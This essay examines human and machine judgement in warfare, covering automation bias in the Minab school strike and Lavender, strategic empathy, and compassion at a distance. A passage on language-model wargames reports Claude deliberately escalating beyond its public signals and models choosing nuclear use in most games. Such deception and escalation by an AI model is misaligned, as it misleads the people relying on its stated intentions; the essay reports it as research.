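People can also do harm by going against a machine. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

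They present this as a case of algorithm aversion, though the crew may have misread the system instead of distrusting it. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing, while men in the control room reported that it was descending. If these men thought the display showed a descent, they were not rejecting its data. Either way, the crew made the wrong judgement despite having correct data, so giving people the last word did not protect the passengers.

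The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system that searches data on suspected combatants in Gaza, is about whether anybody really reviewed its results. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted an intelligence officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The magazine also reported that the army knew that Lavender had marked about one in ten of these people in error. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was just a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the account of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

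These accounts call for different remedies. If reviewers had only 20 seconds, they needed more time and better information. If commanders had accepted that one target in ten would be wrong, an officer who approved a wrong target may have been carrying out the policy as intended, without bias. Making that officer more sceptical would do little good unless the commanders also changed the threshold.

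### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab is the most important recent case, and people often describe it as something an AI did. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's internal investigation. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to wait until after the elections to publish the findings. *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, the Iranian news agency ABNA's account of a *Newsweek* analysis, describes them as still unannounced after the vote.

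An American missile hit a working school on land that had once belonged to the neighbouring base. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to 175, most of them children. Navy Times reports that the school had its own website. Satellite pictures showed a playground and sports markings, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. US forces were using Maven to plan their strikes.

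The officials also gave details that outsiders can't yet check. An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. The site was therefore entered in Maven as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven let staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that the Pentagon had cut the teams who map civilian sites and look for safer ways to strike, and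 that nobody from those teams reviewed Minab.

If this account is right, the staff treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. That is an error of omission, which the West Point experiment couldn't measure. Palantir, Maven's developer, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The staff may therefore have relied on a check that didn't exist.

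The available evidence does not show that an AI chose the school independently or that Maven misread an image. It also does not show how long anyone spent on this target, or whether the person who approved it looked at recent imagery. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, told NDTV he believed a human made the decision with help from AI. He may well be right, but a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on the software.

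It is also impossible to say how much reliance on AI was to blame, because the bad record, the rush, the missing reviewers and the trust in Maven all made hitting the school more likely. A slower staff might have hit it too, but they would have had more chances to notice the playground, and a civilian-harm team's job would have been to look for it.

### What an approval proves

In September 2026 a human rights commission of the US Congress held a hearing on military AI, which Navy Times covered. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person who presses it often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the AI's recommendation.

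Such a challenge can require information from outside the software, as in a case from Iraq that opened the hearing. In 2004 an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could see the man's face for himself, but an officer who sees only what the software displays has no independent information to check it against, however much time there is.

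Another witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, warned against treating AI as the source of every problem, because it can also help to verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. He asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon include information on AI's involvement in its annual reports on civilian casualties. The Pentagon doesn't have to disclose in these reports whether AI contributed to an incident, so the public has no reliable way to find out how often reviewers miss AI's errors.

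An army could measure whether reviewers still judge a machine's recommendations by planting false targets among the real ones during exercises and counting how many they catch. A staff that approved 98% of the real targets would still be exercising control if it caught most of the false ones, but not if it approved 98% of those too. Mysyshyn wants tests to use realistic time pressure, which matters because people who catch errors when they have time may miss them when rushed.

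### Making people think first

A popular remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. For example, an officer could look at current pictures of a site and write down what it seems to be before seeing the database entry. At Minab, an officer who had noticed the playground might have written "school", and the mismatch would have been obvious. At ten minutes per target, the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken twenty officers a little over eight hours each. That is a lot of work, but it was possible for a campaign that the United States planned in advance.

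The aircraft experiments used this order, and the cadets rarely followed wrong advice. But every participant answered first, so we can't tell from the results how much the order helped. People who have committed to an answer may also defend it too stubbornly, and repeat the mistake made aboard the *Vincennes*. Answering first also works only for targets that somebody looks at, so it doesn't help with vehicles that the software never marked.

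Feedback has better experimental support. When Shaw and Nave combined it with payments, participants overrode wrong advice twice as often. An army could give officers feedback in exercises, where the instructors know the right answers. In war, the army would need to investigate its own strikes and tell the officers who approved them what the strikes hit, which is hard without the data Feldstein asked about.

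*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends training, design changes and better procedures, based on cases that include accidents with Tesla's driving software and Army and Navy air defences. The quality of the training probably matters a lot, because if Horowitz and Kahn's curve is right, a short introduction to AI could move officers from distrust to the level of knowledge at which people most readily switch their answers. But their survey compared different people at one moment, so it can't show how a course would affect anyone. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also cite research suggesting that designs that prompt people to verify advice work best, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

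In response to Minab, Palantir added a check to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A source told Bloomberg that it has already found some. The check could well save lives, but it also gives staff a better reason to assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike, so they may be even less likely to catch the errors it misses.

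### An ability unused or lost

None of these experiments shows that deferring to a machine damages judgement. Shaw and Nave's participants used the assistant in a single session, and there is no sign that this made them worse at thinking without it. In the second and third experiments, one randomly placed puzzle came without the assistant. People with no time limit, bonus or feedback solved it 46.9% and 42.4% of the time, about as often as the people in the first experiment who never had the assistant. The comparison is rough because these were different groups of people.

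The effect of money and feedback supports the same conclusion. People who overrode wrong advice twice as often within a few minutes had probably started to use an ability they already had, rather than acquired a new one. If so, the assistant had deprived the other participants of an occasion to use their judgement, but they still had the ability.

Months or years of deference might cause a lasting loss of ability. To show this, researchers would need to find that the same people had become worse at working alone, as the Polish endoscopists may have done. Which remedies can work depends on whether people are still able to judge for themselves. Officers who can judge but don't bother may improve as soon as someone slows the procedure down or tells them the results, but those who have never learned to recognise a doubtful target would gain little from having to write down their own view before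 seeing the machine's advice.

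## Empathy as understanding an adversary

Whether a strike ends a war or widens it depends partly on what the enemy's leaders want and fear. An officer can identify every target correctly and still misjudge how those leaders will respond. Writers on foreign policy call the ability to work out an adversary's wants and fears "strategic empathy", and some expect armed forces to neglect it as they invest in machines.

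### Understanding without agreeing

Strategic empathy means understanding how another party sees its interests, fears and choices. It requires neither sympathy, which involves goodwill, nor agreement. According to Responsible Statecraft's *US strategists lost empathy, along with their wars*, the political thinker Hans Morgenthau believed that statesmen have an ethical duty to cultivate this empathy through study. The essay's example of empathy without sympathy is the American diplomat George Kennan, who understood Stalinism deeply and was completely hostile to it.

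On this account, empathy is useful mainly for telling a rival's vital interests, which it will fight for, from secondary ones it might trade away. The rival's officials may be bluffing, so one has to study the country's history, politics and culture as well as listen to them. The essay argues that American and British officials failed to do this when they ignored warnings that Russia would fight to keep Georgia and Ukraine out of NATO. Others who have studied Russia closely dispute this explanation of its motives, so study doesn't guarantee a single answer.

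The retired American general H. R. McMaster blames such failures on hubris. According to Hinck and Cullen's *Decoding the Adversary*, he thinks that belief in American superiority leads officials to ignore what other countries want and to underestimate those countries' ability to shape events. Officials can make this mistake even when no machine is involved.

Allison Abbe, a psychologist at the US Army War College, thinks the word "empathy" covers too many different things. *Understanding the Adversary* (Abbe, 2023) separates concern for the other person, the motivation to empathise, and perspective-taking, which is working out how things look from the other side. A doctor may need all three, but a strategist mainly needs perspective-taking and can do it without wanting to help the adversary. Hinck and Cullen emphasise emotion more, but the two views are compatible, because an analyst can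 recognise that a foreign leader feels humiliated and predict how the leader will respond without feeling sorry for them.

Abbe says that even small children can take another person's perspective, but that doing so is hard work, so adults tend to fall back on their own. It also takes background knowledge, and strategists usually can't question the person they are trying to understand. Psychologists mostly measure the skill with questionnaires about people's own habits, which show how motivated people are to understand others but not how accurately they do it. This makes it hard to tell whether an army's analysts are getting worse at understanding adversaries.

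Better perspective-taking doesn't always lead to peace. Hinck and Cullen cite research in which considering an issue from another state's perspective increased support for international cooperation, but also studies in which it reduced trust between people who believed their goals were opposed. This loss of trust isn't necessarily a failure of empathy, since some adversaries do want incompatible things.

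### Learning from surprises

The historian Zachary Shore recommends studying "pattern breaks", which are surprising events that affect an adversary or surprising actions it takes. In *Strategic Empathy*, Bidgood, Carlin and colleagues (2023) applied his method to eight such breaks involving the strategic weapons of Russia, North Korea and Iran. They advise analysts to establish the normal pattern first, examine several breaks for the same country, and avoid assuming that it will behave as it has in the past.

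A break in a regular pattern can help reveal an adversary's motives. Suppose a state tests a missile every spring, just as its rival holds military exercises. Its leaders may fear the exercises, or they may want to impress their own public. Twenty years of tests fit both explanations equally well, and more data on ordinary years would not help much. If the rival cancels its exercises one year and the state doesn't test, fear becomes the more likely motive.

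Hinck and Cullen describe two officials who used similar knowledge differently. When the Carter administration was normalising relations with China, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski both knew that China had split with the Soviet Union and wanted to limit Soviet influence. Vance discussed American relations with the Soviets in measured terms, and the talks failed. Brzezinski later called the Soviet Union a threat to global security, shared intelligence on Soviet missile locations with the Chinese, and made progress.

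The case suggests that the skill involves both knowing what an adversary or partner wants and turning that knowledge into words and actions the other side will understand as intended. But Hinck and Cullen's source is Brzezinski's own memoir. He also might have succeeded mainly because he offered more, since the secret intelligence he shared would have been valuable however well he understood the recipient.

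### The crowding-out argument

A clear statement of the worry about machines is Open Forum's *Strategy needs empathy* (2025), which first appeared in the Australian publication *The Strategist*. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Good strategy depends on knowing both what a rival can do and what it intends.
2. Capability can be counted, but intent cannot.
3. Machines are best at collecting and analysing what can be counted.
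4. Institutions put money and attention where machines produce results.
5. They therefore neglect languages, history and regional knowledge.
6. Leaders then misread their rivals more often.

The first step has good support. Robert McNamara, defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, made "empathize with your enemy" the first lesson of his reflections on the war. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that American policymakers had been profoundly ignorant of their adversaries in Afghanistan. Both men were judging in hindsight, but neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate his own side's ignorance.

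The second step is only roughly true. People can count signs of intent, such as field hospitals moved to a border, and estimates of capability are often wrong too. The third step applies to the detection models in Maven, which are used to find vehicles and buildings. It applies less well to language models because they can process speeches, memoirs and newspapers in many languages.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth and fifth steps, and Open Forum offers no data for them. It warns that new technologies put human knowledge "at risk" and urges universities to stop favouring science over the humanities. To show that machines were crowding out regional knowledge, someone would need to compare the numbers of language posts, area specialists and course hours before and after the machines arrived, and rule out other causes such as budget cuts or the hubris that McMaster describes. The sixth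 step would then need evidence that the same institutions had started to make worse predictions. The argument is plausible, but so far it is a warning about what could happen.

### Machines that simulate adversaries

Supporters of AI reply that machines could improve strategic empathy. Working out what an adversary wants and will do is largely prediction in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. If machines become good at it, the economic argument that AI makes human judgement more valuable would not apply to human skill at strategic empathy.

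In *How AI with ‘nurtured consciousness’ could transform warfare*, an essay for the Atlantic Council think tank, James and Brahimi (2025) propose AI systems that learn from an adversary's history, culture and ideology as well as its doctrine. For example, a model trained on Chinese military memoirs might predict that a commander influenced by the 1979 war with Vietnam would be cautious in mountains. They say such systems should be tested against observed behaviour, which is the right standard, but they report no such results. James's firm invests in companies that make military AI.

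Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, came closer to a test when he asked a language model whether Russia would invade Ukraine, as he describes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?* The model's training data ended in the summer of 2021, months before the invasion. Payne asked ten times, and nine times it answered "likely", which means a probability of roughly 60–79% on the British intelligence scale he had given it. Its responses cited Vladimir Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights, and contradicted parts of a psychological portrait by the Russia specialist Fiona Hill.

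This is impressive, but it is only one forecast, and Payne already knew the outcome when he chose the question. A model that rated an invasion likely at every tense border would have passed too. A better test would mix crises that led to an invasion with crises that ended without one, and compare the model's forecasts with forecasts that regional specialists made before the outcomes were known.

### Nuclear crises between language models

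Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once, so each had to anticipate the other. Payne scored actions on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

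| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average forecast error without a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 points |

The models predicted each other's actions fairly well in games without a deadline, but their errors became disastrous in games that ended at a fixed turn. In one of these, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would mobilise its conventional forces. Instead, GPT-5.2 chose a large campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, and the simulation's random accidents turned this into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had learned GPT-5.2's pattern of restraint but failed to predict the break from it, although the approaching deadline was a good reason to expect one.

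The models also assumed that the other side thought as they did, a mistake familiar from human diplomacy. Claude often escalated further than it had announced. GPT-5.2, which was usually cautious and consistent, attributed this to poor self-control, but Claude's private reasoning showed that it was deliberate.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. This matters for anyone who wants to use such models to simulate human leaders, because Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis through concessions. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained both men, but also that people may have avoided nuclear war partly by luck.

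*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also reports an effect of deadlines, in a separate experiment where four models played 320 games. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, 42.5% of those where players could communicate, and all of those where players knew there would be exactly ten rounds. Players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it, since they can't be punished or rewarded later. A player who expects betrayal in the last round has less reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start.

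Other results suggest that small changes to a game can matter as much as which model plays it. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a border crisis in which the models kept finding ways to avoid war. When the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. The cause is uncertain because each version was run only a few times and the models could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu.

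Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models are evidence about models and only weak evidence of how people would behave. They also suspect that the training data are skewed. In public, states exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public statements therefore learns what a government wants its enemies to think. Human analysts have the same problem, but some have also met privately with the other side.

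### Models compared with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models asked to simulate such teams. The real and simulated teams advised the US president in an imaginary crisis with China near Taiwan. Both the experts and the models changed their advice according to whether China seemed to want escalation. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9.

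The models' choices didn't change significantly even when Lamparth and colleagues described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, and the simulated team discussions showed what they called a "farcical harmony". Strategic empathy depends on noticing how leaders differ, so this insensitivity is a more serious weakness than disagreeing with the experts about some actions. These models are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better.

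A newer comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), used students instead of experts. It gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of students in four crisis simulations. The models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% of the time in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students' choice about 17–33% of the time. Another group of students might also have chosen differently from the first, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a model misunderstood the situation.

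The models in this study mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and rarely reasoned like an adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame in which experts noticed something similar. In November 2025, fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT 4.0, which acted as Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the simulated Russia blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage that made the inspection look like aggression. The NATO players disagreed about whether to keep up the pressure.

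Specialists on Russia found this behaviour coherent but too rational. The simulated Russia never made a nuclear threat or acted out of wounded pride, and it didn't show the deep suspicion of the West that the specialists consider central to Russian thinking. Wolfe points to the instructions as an explanation, since they penalised escalation and described Russian institutions without profiling Putin. The players also struggled to interpret Russia's intentions, because the model's explanations tended to cover what a move achieved and not the reason for it. No human team played Russia for comparison, so this assessment depends on Western experts' idea of how Russia behaves, which could be wrong.

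As a remedy, Wolfe proposes adding a profile of the leader's fears, habits and tolerance for risk. But people who know Russia have to write that profile and judge whether the resulting behaviour is realistic. Here the machine depends on regional knowledge rather than replacing it, which makes the neglect described in the crowding-out argument more harmful. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, is more sceptical, doubting that even a model that mirrored human decisions could capture how odd people are.

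It is also hard to tell whether a model understands an adversary or is repeating a stereotype. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied which country was making the decision, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when the country was North Korea. This may reflect real knowledge of North Korean strategy or just the country's reputation, and the study was not designed to tell which. The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

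None of these studies tested whether models predict the decisions of real foreign leaders as well as specialists do. They show that models can play a plausible adversary, which is useful for training, but they don't show that a leader should trust a model's account of a particular opponent.

### What a leader could still lose

But suppose a machine gives a president an accurate report that a rival will withdraw his troops if he can present it as a victory, but will fight if the president humiliates him in public. For this one decision, the president may have lost nothing by relying on the machine. Few leaders have known their opponents' languages and histories well. Most have relied on ambassadors and other advisers, and an accurate report from a machine is an improvement when those advisers are mistaken.

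The president still has to use the account, and the talks with China suggest that two people can use the same facts very differently. If the rival says something unexpected in a meeting, the president has to decide within seconds whether it is a threat or an opening. Someone who has tried to see the dispute from the other side may judge this better than someone who has only read the conclusion, although no study cited here tests this. A leader may also find it easier to dismiss an unwelcome conclusion in a report than one they reached themselves, particularly if the conclusion is that their own country looks threatening.

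Whether the president has also neglected a duty depends on why, in Morgenthau's view, statesmen should cultivate empathy. If it is because empathy leads to better policy, they can leave the work to any person or machine that does it well. If they owe empathy to the people they may have to fight, reading a summary seems a poor way to fulfil that duty.

The government as a whole has more to lose than the president. The example assumes the machine's account is accurate, but in a real crisis nobody knows that in advance. An adviser who has spent years on the country can compare the account with other evidence, call a contact there, and notice when the rival stops behaving as expected. If the government has let such people go because the machine was usually right, the president will have nobody to ask when the rival does something unexpected, and replacements would take years to train.

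## Empathy as compassion for the people harmed

Empathy can also mean compassion for the people a decision will harm. This compassion can lead a soldier to hold back even when an attack would be lawful and accurate. Critics of delegation fear that machines will remove this restraint from war. Some defenders think war would be more humane with less emotion of any kind.

### What restrained Scharre's team

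In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre recalls an Afghan girl who circled his sniper team with her goats and put the soldiers in danger. Taliban fighters came soon after she left, the gunfire brought out a crowd of hostile villagers, and the team had to radio for help to get away. Yet when the soldiers discussed the mission back at the safe house, nobody suggested shooting her.

Scharre writes that "no one needed to appeal to empathy", because the soldiers all knew that shooting the girl would have been wrong. They may all have felt so much for her that nobody had to mention it, or they may have learned long before that one doesn't kill small children and no longer needed to feel anything to know it. The story fits both explanations. The discussion also took place afterwards and in safety, so it is better evidence of what the soldiers believed than of what stopped them on the mountain. At the time,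 they had not yet realised that the chirping they heard came from her radio, and a shot would have alerted the village.

The laws of war permit soldiers to shoot a combatant but don't oblige them to, so a rule against shooting young children could also have protected the girl. Exceptions make such a rule difficult, since most people would want one for a child about to set off a bomb in a crowd. (Officials who apply welfare rules face a similar problem with mercy.) But a rule has one advantage over compassion, because it also protects the child from a soldier who feels none.

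In *War and Technology*, French retells a case from Somalia in 1992. Michael Campbell, a colonel in the US Marines, had orders to destroy three tanks outside a poor settlement. As his unit approached, the tanks' turrets turned towards it, and his subordinates urgently asked to fire first. Something made Campbell hesitate. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The enemy had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing in them. French asks how much harder it would have been to wait if an AI system had marked the tanks as urgent targets.

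Campbell's subordinates were wrong about who was in the tanks, so better sensors might have saved the children even if nobody had felt compassion. Scharre's team, however, knew what the girl was doing, so more accurate information would only have confirmed that they could lawfully kill her.

### Weapons without anger

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whose prediction Vallor borrowed for her thought experiment, sees emotion mainly as a danger. His argument runs:

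1. Soldiers commit many war crimes out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge.
2. Engineers can build weapons that have none of these emotions.
3. They can also program the weapons to obey the laws of war.
4. Such weapons would therefore break those laws less often than soldiers do.

Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes Scharre's summary of the view that autonomous weapons would be unable to break the law and could stop killing the instant it became unlawful. Article 36 itself wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

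The third step is the hardest to defend. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the critics' core objection to autonomous weapons is that technical limits will prevent computers from reliably telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. This objection gets weaker as the technology improves. Scharre's case raises a different problem, because a machine programmed to kill lawful combatants would have attacked the girl without breaking any law. Arkin's supporters can reply that engineers could program the weapon to be stricter than the law, but the engineers would have to anticipate cases like hers.

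A related argument concerns identification more than emotion. If soldiers kill civilians because they mistake them for fighters, machines that identify people better could save lives. Misidentification led to close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to a note in *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023). The note cites *Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 report by Larry Lewis for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation.

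The figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not whether machines would do better. Even perfect identification would leave the other half of the casualties. Suppose better software prevents 60% of misidentifications. About 50 of every 100 civilian casualties come from misidentification, so the software would prevent 30 and leave 70. If the army then carried out over 43% more strikes because they seemed safer, it would harm more civilians than before.

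A soldier can have better identification software and still care who gets hurt. To justify removing the soldier, defenders must therefore also claim that people make worse decisions than machines with the same information. Arkin tries to support that claim with his argument about emotion.

### Killing without hatred

Renic and Schwarz accept that rage, fear and hatred cause atrocities, but they object that Arkin's supporters overlook violence that people carry out calmly, as part of a system. In the Second Boer War, for example, British forces swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead. This encouraged soldiers to treat almost anyone in local dress as an enemy, and an American medic called the result "a real incentivizing of death".

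Renic and Schwarz explain how ordinary people come to take part in such killing by drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken moral inhibitions. Authorisation makes people feel that someone above them has taken over the moral decision. Routinisation breaks the work into small tasks, so people less often have to ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem less than human, and can also reduce the killers to parts of a machine.

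Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to intensify all three. They predict that operators will defer to a computer that seems more rational than they are, that programmers, commanders and operators will each handle only part of the process, and that the target will be a statistical pattern that nobody has to see as a person. In Tank's *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz extends the argument to decision-support systems such as Lavender. These systems keep a person in the process, but she thinks they push that person to prioritise speed and scale.

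The comparison with history has limits. Renic and Schwarz say that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide, and in their historical examples people did all the killing without such weapons. Part of the problem in Vietnam was a measure of success that rewarded kills and gave no credit for sparing anyone. The same kind of calculation could restrain an army if its commanders attached a heavy penalty to a wrong strike.

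But a machine would apply a low value on civilian lives just as consistently as a high one. If commanders care too little about civilians, soldiers can refuse or delay an order, or report what they have seen, as Hugh Thompson did at My Lai. Replacing soldiers with emotionless weapons would remove this safeguard as well as the risk of soldiers killing out of revenge. Arkin's weapons might therefore reduce civilian deaths in an army with careful commanders and undisciplined troops, but increase them in one with ruthless commanders.

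The American drone campaign suggests that leaders can also grow careless. Officials first justified the strikes as a response to confirmed, top-level terrorists, but Renic and Schwarz say that standards slipped as the killing became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms, which shows that a leader can notice the problem and try to correct it. Renic and Schwarz note that the dehumanisation occurred mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts of the drone crews describe intimacy and strain. This fits Hovd's view that leaders are more at risk than operators.

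### When empathy feeds violence

The psychologist Paul Bloom objects to relying on empathy at all. He argues that people feel more for those who are close or similar to them, and that feeling for victims can make people want to hurt whoever harmed them. The Atlantic's *The Dark Side of Empathy* opens with his admission that he would take some satisfaction in the deaths of the leaders of ISIS. He says he doesn't fear them, find them disgusting or think of them as less than human, so the usual explanations for such malice don't apply.

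If Bloom is right, compassion and revenge are harder to separate than either side in the debate about robots assumes. A soldier who shoots prisoners after a friend's death may be acting on feelings for the friend. Partiality can also lead to deaths when no one is angry, as when the Hungarian cadets put their own troops' safety ahead of civilians'.

People's concern for strangers also depends on what they know about them. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch ran five experiments in which 2,204 people considered a pilot's choice to bomb a dangerous enemy target when doing so would also kill a bystander. Few supported the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when they didn't know who the bystander was. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since an unknown person near a dangerous enemy could be another enemy.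 But targeting software that shows only a building doesn't identify anyone inside, so officers may give their deaths less weight.

Bloom's objection applies mainly to feeling what another person feels. People can care about others without sharing their feelings, and can extend that concern to strangers and even enemies. A commander who insists on knowing how many civilians live near a target shows compassion in this sense, whatever the commander feels at that moment.

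### Experiments on killing at a distance

A long tradition holds that distance makes killing easier. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* quotes the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who tied moral inhibitions to physical closeness. The best-known experimental support is Stanley Milgram's 1965 follow-up to his obedience studies, in which participants were less willing to obey orders to hurt someone when that person was closer to them.

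Researchers can't ask people to kill each other, so Abraham Rutchick and colleagues used ladybirds in a 2017 experiment. They told students they were testing an insect-crushing machine, but the machine didn't harm any insects. Each student had to kill at least two of ten ladybirds. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others controlled it from another room and watched by video. The study had 317 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. Those in another room killed more ladybirds. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) reports that it made little difference whether they believed the machine was nearby or on the other side of the country. This suggests that being in the same room as the machine matters more than how far away it is.

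*Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with the same machine, analysed 205 students. On average, those in the same room as the machine killed about 6.4 of the ten ladybirds and those in another room about 7.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the remote group felt less bad, averaging 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative emotion, compared with 5.91 for the students beside the machine. In the 2017 experiment, by contrast, distance affected the killing but had no significant effect on emotions.

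Both experiments' results point in the same direction, so distance may have a small effect on each. Katz and colleagues recruited enough students to detect a moderate effect on killing but could easily have missed a small one. They also found that students who felt less bad killed more, which fits the idea that unpleasant feelings hold people back from killing. However, the students rated their feelings only after they had finished, so those who had killed many ladybirds may have played down their discomfort to justify the killing.

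An experiment with human figures gives even weaker evidence. Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016), in *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people who saw virtual soldiers and civilians from the ground or from above. Half had to shoot the soldiers and half only had to spot them. In the shooting group, two measures suggested less attention and arousal when people looked from above. But the measure the researchers had expected to reveal moral conflict showed no effect specific to shooting, and people shot just as quickly from above. Only the shooting group heard gunfire and saw their targets fall, so the difference in arousal may have had nothing to do with morality.

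None of these experiments involved a real enemy, a chain of command or a human death. They make it plausible that distance dulls people's feelings about killing, but they can't show how often a soldier would fire because of it.

### What drone crews report

Drone crews kill people from thousands of miles away, but distance alone does not seem to remove their compassion. Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown drones, interviewed 111 crew members from 13 squadrons who had killed people using drones. About 74% reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around*. More than 20% had felt both positive and negative emotions about the same event, and none compared the work to a video game. Reactions were most common after strikes that harmed or nearly harmed civilians or their property, and after strikes in which friendly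 troops were in danger.

Emotions after a strike don't protect the person it killed, so it matters more whether crews ever held back. About 4% of crew members, or four or five people, had avoided a strike because they did not want to kill, and half of these had tried to hide it from their superiors. C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015) reports that Campo found 22 cases in which crews had permission to fire but didn't, because they thought the situation didn't call for it or the strike would cause too much collateral damage.

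This is good evidence that some restraint survives at a distance. To judge how much, we would need to know how many strikes the crews carried out and how often soldiers on the ground hold back in similar situations. Crew members may also have wanted to appear thoughtful to a fellow officer. Holding fire to limit collateral damage could reflect obedience to the rules as well as compassion.

Studies have found less mental illness among drone operators than the popular image of the traumatised drone pilot might suggest. Petras and colleagues cite research in which 4% of US Air Force drone operators screened positive for a high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with an estimated 12–17% of veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the rate among drone operators as comparable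 to that of some combat troops, but the main figures it gives are 8.2% for US Army drone operators within two years and 10–18% for deployed combat troops. In a small Israeli study of 41 operators, *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016), average scores for depression and anxiety were below the level for a diagnosis.

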